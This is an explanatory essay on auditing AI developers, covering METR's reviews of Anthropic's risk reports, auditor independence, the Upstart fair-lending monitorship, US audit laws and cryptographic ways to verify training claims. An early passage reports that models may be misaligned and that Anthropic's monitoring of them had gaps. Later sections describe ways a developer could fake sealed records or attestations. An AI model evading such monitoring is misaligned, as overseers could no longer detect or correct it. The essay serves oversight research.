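METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments with access to unpublished material. Its October 2026 review shows how much that material can change an outsider's opinion.

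Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer didn't intend. The argument rested on eight claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm.

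Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They describe the review as "relatively lightweight". They did not search the company's files or query its monitoring systems directly.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is much more worrying than it first appears, because Anthropic is working hard to make its models more capable.

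The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers could learn that the monitoring had gaps, because the public report's appendix on monitoring has a subsection on its limitations, but they couldn't see these examples.

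The same could happen with a trade-off. A developer might truthfully publish that a filter "sometimes blocks legitimate medical questions", while its internal report showed that one blocked question came from a nurse asking about a child's overdose. An auditor who saw the question could tell the public that the problem was worse than it sounded, even if the company kept the details secret. But if the company had left the question out of its internal report too, an auditor who read only that report wouldn't know the question had been blocked.

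Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. METR had already disagreed with the company in a review dated May 2026, finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR then updated the review in anticipation of changes to the report, published both versions, and explained how they differed.

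### More access, more redactions

Anthropic gave METR far more access soon afterwards. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, with company hardware and a place to work (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

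METR used extensive unpublished data in two reports on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions in that assessment, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

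METR was allowed to say that this had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than a silent redaction, because readers can see that the conclusion depends on hidden evidence and treat that conclusion as the judgement of a few specialists. Here the specialists themselves were unsure, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

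An audit of a trade-off would run into the same problem with data mixes and training settings. The auditor could publish how satisfied each group was with each version, but might have to ask readers to take it on trust that the developer couldn't have done better.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers don't have to rely on their judgement. Cotra, who works at METR, also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove, and that auditors should instead investigate the important questions themselves. For trade-offs, auditors will probably have to both check claims and investigate. They could check a developer's claims if it wrote a proper record, but if it wrote nothing, they would have to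 find out for themselves whether there had been a better version.

### Who can be called independent

Freedom to publish doesn't make an auditor independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would often have to step aside.

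Gyges wrote this in September, before METR's embedded staff began work. The November reports show that the staff were willing to contradict the company on an important point, which counts against the idea that the arrangement is for show. But the point about authority still holds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't end its supervision because it dislikes a report.

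Brundage and colleagues propose several protections. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the company and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

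Readers can't judge any of this unless the audit report describes it, and few reports do. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. Only three gave any information about how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three mostly covered the people hired to provide a human comparison for the model. Seven described the evaluators' access or resources, and none stated what would make its findings out of date.

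The study scored how fully each report described the evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. A report that said there had been no outside review, and explained why, could get full marks for that item. The low scores therefore show only that readers had little means of finding out whether the evaluators were biased.

Staufer and colleagues suggest an "audit card" to accompany each report, covering who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. For an audit of a trade-off, the card would also need to cover who chose the rejected versions that the auditor tested.

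Rules rarely require this sort of disclosure. Of the 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents in the study, eight required or recommended reporting on matters such as selection and pay, and two on the auditors' access and resources. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed said people currently judge evaluators informally, by reputation and past work. This may be enough while the field is small and everyone knows each other, but that closeness also makes Gyges uneasy.

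### The Upstart monitorship

The closest precedent for auditing a trade-off itself comes from consumer lending. Upstart, an American company, uses machine learning to assess loan applicants, and its model has considered their education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, published *Educational Redlining*, which compared loan offers for hypothetical applicants who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

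That black-box test couldn't show whether a fairer model was available. In December 2020, Upstart, the campaign group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to have Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examine the model as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

The monitor found that Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. It then looked for a "less discriminatory alternative", a version of the model that would shrink the gap and still predict repayment well enough for the business. Under US regulators' approach to fair-lending law at the time, a lender could be liable for using a model with unequal effects if such an alternative existed.

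A common measure of the gap is the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by another's. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. An alternative model that still approved 60% of white applicants but 51% of Black applicants would raise the ratio to 0.85, and 60 more of every 1,000 Black applicants would get a loan.

The search produced alternatives with smaller disparities, but Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up to use one. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with that question unresolved. The monitor could recommend a less discriminatory model but had no power to make Upstart use it.

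Statistics alone could not have settled the argument, because either side could have found a respectable test that supported its position. Suppose the current model correctly predicts repayment for 90.0% of 10,000 past loans and the alternative for 89.6%. The margin of error on each figure is about 0.6 percentage points, so the difference looks like noise. But both models were tested on the same loans, so they can also be compared on only the loans where they disagree. Suppose there are 200 of these, and the current model is right on 120 and the alternative on 80. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time.

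Even if everyone agreed that the 0.4-point loss was real, they would still have to decide whether it was worth 60 more approvals per 1,000 Black applicants. Small losses could also add up under a rule that allowed them. A lender that gave up 0.4 points at each of five updates would lose 2 points in total, which is enough for its investors to notice.

The comparison with language models fails in several places. A monitor can use repayment records to measure a credit model's errors fairly directly, at least for applicants who got a loan. There is no similar record of whether an answer about religion or politics was right for the person who asked. Fair-lending law also lists the characteristics that matter, such as race and sex, while a chatbot's developer has to decide whether to count Yoruba speakers, rural users or people who dislike blunt answers as a group.

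Cost may be the biggest difference. A monitor can try many versions of a small credit model, whereas each full-size version of a leading language model can take months and a great deal of money to train. An auditor could search among small pilot models, but their trade-offs may not carry over to the full-size one. The Upstart approach suits filters better, because their thresholds are easy to change. An auditor could ask Anthropic to run its cyber filters at 20 settings and see how many programmers and how many attacks each setting would block.

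The Upstart case also shows that a good audit can narrow a disagreement without ending it. By the end, the parties were arguing about how much of one goal to give up for the other, which an auditor can't decide for them. They no longer disputed whether the model treated groups differently or whether alternatives existed.

### What US law requires

American rules are moving towards regular audits of AI companies, though mostly to prevent disasters. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

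On 29 September 2026, companies signed the federal government's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

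California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how they use outside assessors and how they consider the adequacy of their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The second of these comes closest to requiring an explanation of a choice. Developers may redact trade secrets, but they must keep the full version for five years and, as far as the reasons for redacting allow, describe the nature of the redactions and justify them.

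The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A developer could break this rule by lying about how well its filters stop requests for help with biological weapons, but almost certainly not by lying about having annotators in 40 countries. The second lie might still break ordinary consumer-protection law if it misled customers.

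New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article from The Paypers, they will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The state can also penalise developers for false statements in their filings.

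None of these rules requires a developer to measure whose values its model reflects, or to disclose a rejected version that served more people. They cover only robustness, and only where a failure could be catastrophic. The Illinois law closely resembles the other two, so its audits will probably have the same focus. An auditor could then approve a company's safeguards without asking how many harmless requests they block. The rules on false statements may encourage silence about trade-offs, since a company that publishes nothing about a rejected version can't be accused of describing it falsely.

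US law does cover differences between groups in some narrower settings. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary, including ratios like the one for Upstart, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audits compare outcomes under the tool the employer uses but don't require anyone to look for a fairer one, so an employer can comply fully without learning how much fairer another tool would have been.

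## Proving claims about training without revealing the data

An auditor inside a company can read its files, but everyone else has to trust the auditor. For some claims about training, cryptography can replace part of that trust. For example, a developer could prove that at least 2% of its comparisons are recorded as coming from Yoruba speakers, without showing anyone the comparisons. The simplest of these methods adds almost no computation, while the most demanding can make a step of training take about a thousand times as long.

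### Sealing a record before release

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of its trade-off record before releasing a model and keep the record itself private. If the developer later shows the record to an auditor, the auditor can compute its hash and compare it with the published one. If they match, nobody has altered the record since the hash was published.

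Short files need extra protection. If the sealed file contained only "A", "B" or "C", anyone could hash all three letters and see which one matched. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) applies the standard remedy of adding a random number before hashing. For a whole dataset, it uses a Merkle tree, which hashes each document and then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. The developer can later reveal one document and prove that it belonged to the dataset without revealing the rest.

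Companies already use hashes in this way. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its models have found, with 7,349 hashes as of 2 November. When it publishes the details of a flaw, anyone can check them against the hash. But the ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than when it computed or listed the hash. A developer that hashes a trade-off record should have somebody else date it, for instance by posting the hash to an independent log.

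A developer could still cheat by sealing several records. In the invented record, the team could have sealed two rules in March, one with a 5% limit on attack success and one with a 7% limit, then waited for the scores in May and opened whichever rule favoured the run it preferred. To prevent this, the log would have to show how many records the developer had sealed for each model, and the developer would eventually have to open them all. Anthropic's ledger keeps withdrawn entries on the list and marks them as withdrawn, which is useful here.

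A matching hash shows only that a record has not changed since it was hashed. If the developer recorded a false score, the hash will still match.

### Signed measurements

To show that a score is real, a developer can have a chip measure it and sign the result. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, which the rest of the machine can't read or interfere with. The enclave can produce an attestation, a signed statement that it ran a particular program (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025).

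Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, used attestations to make model cards checkable. Their system, Laminator, runs a separate small program for each kind of claim:

1. One program reads the training set, works out the share of records from each group and hashes the set. The chip signs the shares and the hash together.
2. Another reads the training set, the model's design and the training configuration, and trains the model. The chip signs the hashes of all four.
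3. A third reads the trained model and a test set, and runs the test. The chip signs both hashes and the score.

The signed statements might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes. The configuration column stands for both the design and the training settings.

| Statement | Training set | Configuration | Model | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group shares | 7f3a | | | | 48% women |
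| Training | 7f3a | c21e | 90bd | | |
| Test | | | 90bd | 55f0 | 81% accuracy |

A verifier first checks the signatures against the chipmaker's public key and confirms that it has approved the programs. It then compares the hashes. Because 7f3a appears in the first two rows, the group shares describe the data that trained the model. Because 90bd appears in the last two rows, the score belongs to that model. If the developer had swapped in a better model for the test, the hashes wouldn't match. An outside body can certify that 55f0 is the hash of a standard test set, so the developer can't substitute an easier one.

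The measuring and signing added between 0.36% and 2.05% to the time needed to compute group shares, at most 0.32% to training time and at most 0.35% to the time for an accuracy test. Attesting every answer added far more, between 40% and nearly 4,000%, because these models took only a fraction of a second to produce an answer.

However, Duddu and colleagues compared these jobs with the same jobs already running inside an enclave, so the percentages leave out the overhead of moving them there. They used ordinary processors (CPUs) instead of the graphics chips (GPUs) on which companies train language models, and their models had only 12,290 to 14.7 million parameters. Training one with fewer than 2 million parameters on 37,500 film reviews took about two and a half days.

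*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full training inside CPU enclaves as often impractical, especially for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a workaround for fine-tuning. The training runs at full speed on ordinary chips, and the developer commits to hashes of the model's state at regular points. An enclave later recomputes parts of the run to check that the results match the committed hashes.

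Attestations also depend on the chip's key staying secret. In 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest protections from all three chipmakers. The attacker needs control of the machine's operating system and has to place a small, cheap device between a memory chip and the motherboard. A stranger would struggle to get that access, but a developer attesting its own training owns the machines. The researchers extracted signing keys from machines that still passed as fully trusted, and a developer with such a key could sign any score it liked. An attestation would therefore be more convincing if the machines were in a building the developer didn't control.

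### Proving who supplied the comparisons

An earlier paper, *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023), tested ways to prove the share of training records from each group while keeping the data private. In one of them, the verifier guesses the share from the finished model's weights. To learn how, the verifier first trains many small models on data with known shares and learns to tell them apart.

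Inferring the make-up of training data from a model's weights worked perfectly on census data that contained only women or no women. When half the records were of women, the method recognised only 13% of the models that met the target, at a setting meant to wrongly accept 5% of the others. It only had to get within 10 percentage points. An auditor who holds a model's weights therefore shouldn't expect to infer the make-up of the annotator pool from them.

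A cryptographic method made no such errors. The developer splits each number into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, and sends one part to each of two servers run by separate organisations. Together, the servers can calculate each group's share of the data. Neither can read the data alone, so the data stay private unless the servers secretly cooperate. Calculating the shares took few resources, but the servers also had to train the model jointly to prove that it came from those records. For small models, this took 18 to 35 minutes and between 229 and 1,438 gigabytes of communication.

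For an annotator pool, the program should count the comparisons from each country instead of the number of countries, since one country can supply nearly all the comparisons. A useful statement would be that no country supplied more than 15% of the comparisons and that each of 20 language groups supplied at least 2%. Thresholds like these also protect the privacy of someone who is the only annotator from a small country.

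The program also has to count the file that enters training after all filtering, including any weights on individual comparisons. If the developer instead attests the raw comparisons and then discards every vote that disagrees with the majority, the attested shares will not describe what the reward model learned.

With RLHF, one statement has to link the preference comparisons to a reward model, and another has to link that reward model to the finished language model. Without the second, a developer could train a reward model on a diverse pool of comparisons, attest to it, and then train the language model with a different one. If the training combines several reward signals, the attested configuration also has to include their weights.

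### Proving each step of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a computation on secret data gave a certain result, without revealing anything else about the data and without anyone having to trust a chipmaker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the usual approach. The developer writes the computation as a very large set of equations and commits to the numbers in them. It then answers random challenges about the equations, which a dishonest developer would almost certainly fail. Each round of challenges halves the problem, so checking a sum of about a billion terms takes only 30 rounds.

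Producing the proof is the slow part. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving a step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a final proof that a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second. Proving 10,000 steps would therefore take two to four days, compared with about two to four weeks for *VeriLoRA*. But the survey gives no model size for the faster system, so the difference may be due to a smaller model.

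Both systems prove that a model was fine-tuned on a declared dataset. RLHF would be harder to prove, because the proof would also have to cover how new answers are generated and scored during training.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model, so they prove a test result instead. The developer seals the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves how well the sealed model did on those texts. For texts of 512 tokens, proving the model's main operations took 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with one of 13 billion. These times don't cover a complete proof.

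Such proofs could help auditors check versions of a model that the developer rejected. The developer could seal run B when rejecting it, and later prove B's score on an auditor's prompts without handing over the weights. At 131 seconds per prompt, 2,000 prompts would take about three days on one chip. But the proof doesn't cover how B was trained, so the developer could seal a deliberately poor model and call it B. The score also has to come from a formula, such as the probability that the model gives to a particular refusal, so it can't measure whether Yoruba speakers are satisfied with the model's answers.

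Proofs are getting faster, at least when a model is only answering questions, not being trained. Xia and colleagues cite a company that reports proving the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second.

### Replaying part of the training

A verifier with access to the training data, code and checkpoints can use methods that need less computation. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) relies on the fact that a model predicts text best just after training on it. Suppose a developer says that it used a certain batch between checkpoints 9 and 10. The verifier measures how well each checkpoint predicts that batch, and should see a jump at checkpoint 10. If there is no jump, the developer may have skipped the batch or faked the checkpoint. The developer must also order the data using a hash of the dataset, so that it can't choose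 an order that steers training towards a model it has already made.

These tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. They worked on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on Pythia models with up to a billion. A verifier can't test whether a model has memorized data that the verifier has never seen. It can catch secret additions by rerunning a suspicious stretch of training, but it can still miss small ones. The method doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the data don't exist before training starts. It might suit the reward model, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

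*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the developer keeps a signed log of every update to the model, and the system replays a random sample of them. With a model of 2.02 billion parameters, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The system replayed 1% of updates, which would give it a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 false updates, but under a 10% chance if there were only ten. The fast version also assumes that the developer cannot forge a scrambled program running on the developer's own machines, though a determined company might manage it.

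### Running a test that neither side can see

An attested test can protect the secrets of both the auditor and the developer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the auditor loads an encrypted test into an enclave and the developer loads an encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result, with a signature that ties the result to that test and model. The signed result goes into a public log, and users can later check that their answers come from the model that was tested.

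Readers still couldn't see the questions in a private test such as Gray Swan's, but they could confirm that every company's model was tested on the same ones. A developer could also put runs A and B through the same sealed test and publish both scores.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on CPUs at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. At these rates, checking a refusal rate with 2,500 requests and 1.5 million tokens would take more than nine days and cost $87, compared with about two hours and $1.80 on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure GPUs could reduce the cost to about five times that of an ordinary GPU.

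Compressing the model to fit in the enclave's limited memory also lowered its score on a knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. A compressed copy might refuse different requests than the full model does, so a developer that audits the copy has to show that the results hold for the full model.

The methods differ widely in what they confirm and in how large a model they have handled:

| Method | What it can confirm | Largest model tested | Cost |
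|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Which data, settings and scores belong to a model | 14.7 million parameters | Up to 2% extra, once inside an enclave |
| Choi and colleagues | That the declared data match the checkpoints | 1 billion | 1.3% of training compute, plus any reruns |
| Liu and Sharma | That training followed the declared updates | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time |
| *VeriLoRA* | Each step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the step |
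| Liang and colleagues | A sealed model's score on an auditor's texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, main operations only |
| Schnabl and colleagues | A model's score on a private test | 8 billion, compressed | About 48 times the GPU price |

None of these tests involved a complete training run of a model as large as those that leading companies sell.

### Publishing everything instead

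A developer that publishes its data, code and checkpoints needs much less cryptography, because anyone can rerun a stage of training and compare the results. Two language models, OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and Apertus from a group of Swiss public institutions, were released roughly this way in 2025. EleutherAI, which developed the older Pythia models, published the exact order of their training data, which let Choi and colleagues try their tests on someone else's models.

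Publishing only a model's weights is much less useful than a full release because, as Liu and Sharma point out, it leaves out the training data, procedure and settings. A full release can include the mix of data, the weight on each reward and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. An outsider can then change one of these, rerun the stage and measure what the developer gave up. They can also try options the developer never considered. They can't add ratings from annotators who were never hired, though, and they can't see which versions the developer trained and discarded unless the developer releases those too.

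The cost of a rerun depends mostly on which training stage is rerun. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour.

| Stage | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | $90 |
| Pretraining the same model on 5 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²³ | $440,000 |
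| Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $13 million |

Reinforcement learning takes more computing than the rule suggests, because the model also has to write the answers. Even so, a university could afford to rerun many of the stages in which developers balance safety data against helpfulness data. But Choi and colleagues calculate that a government rerunning the full training of every model would need as much computing as all the developers combined. Small differences between chips also mean that two runs never produce exactly the same weights, so the checker has to decide how large a difference to accept.

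Most leading companies won't publish everything. Even an open project should keep its annotators' names private, so it might still want to attest to the make-up of its annotator pool.

### Where proof stops

All these methods assume the group labels are correct. If an annotation company records a worker in Nairobi as living in Lagos, the program will include the false label in its count and the chip will sign the total. Someone still has to check a sample of the records against the real people they describe.

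A signed score is also little evidence of the test's quality. An attack success rate of 4% could come from weak attacks, and the attestation would still be valid. Duddu and colleagues similarly point out that an attestation of training can confirm that a developer used a privacy-protecting method, but not that the developer implemented it correctly.

Hashes are also weak proof that something was absent from a developer's data, because they match only exact copies, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes. A developer could train on slightly reworded test questions and still show that none of the original questions' hashes appeared in its dataset.

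Proving that the list of rejected options is complete is harder still. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for tamper-proof devices that would record how much computing each chip did and help prove that certain operations never happened. According to the paper, the design needs more research before it could withstand a determined opponent. If the devices worked and showed that a company's chips had done a million chip-days of computing, but the listed runs accounted for only 940,000, an auditor would know to ask about the other 60,000. But the records would not reveal an option that the company ruled out in a meeting, because it would have used no computing.

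Cryptography can come close to proving why a developer made a choice. If the developer seals its rule before testing and then attests the scores, anyone who later sees both can confirm that the rule selects run A. They still won't know why the limit was 5%. A team that wanted a cheap model, and had guessed from earlier experiments that B's result would be about 7%, could have sealed the same rule.
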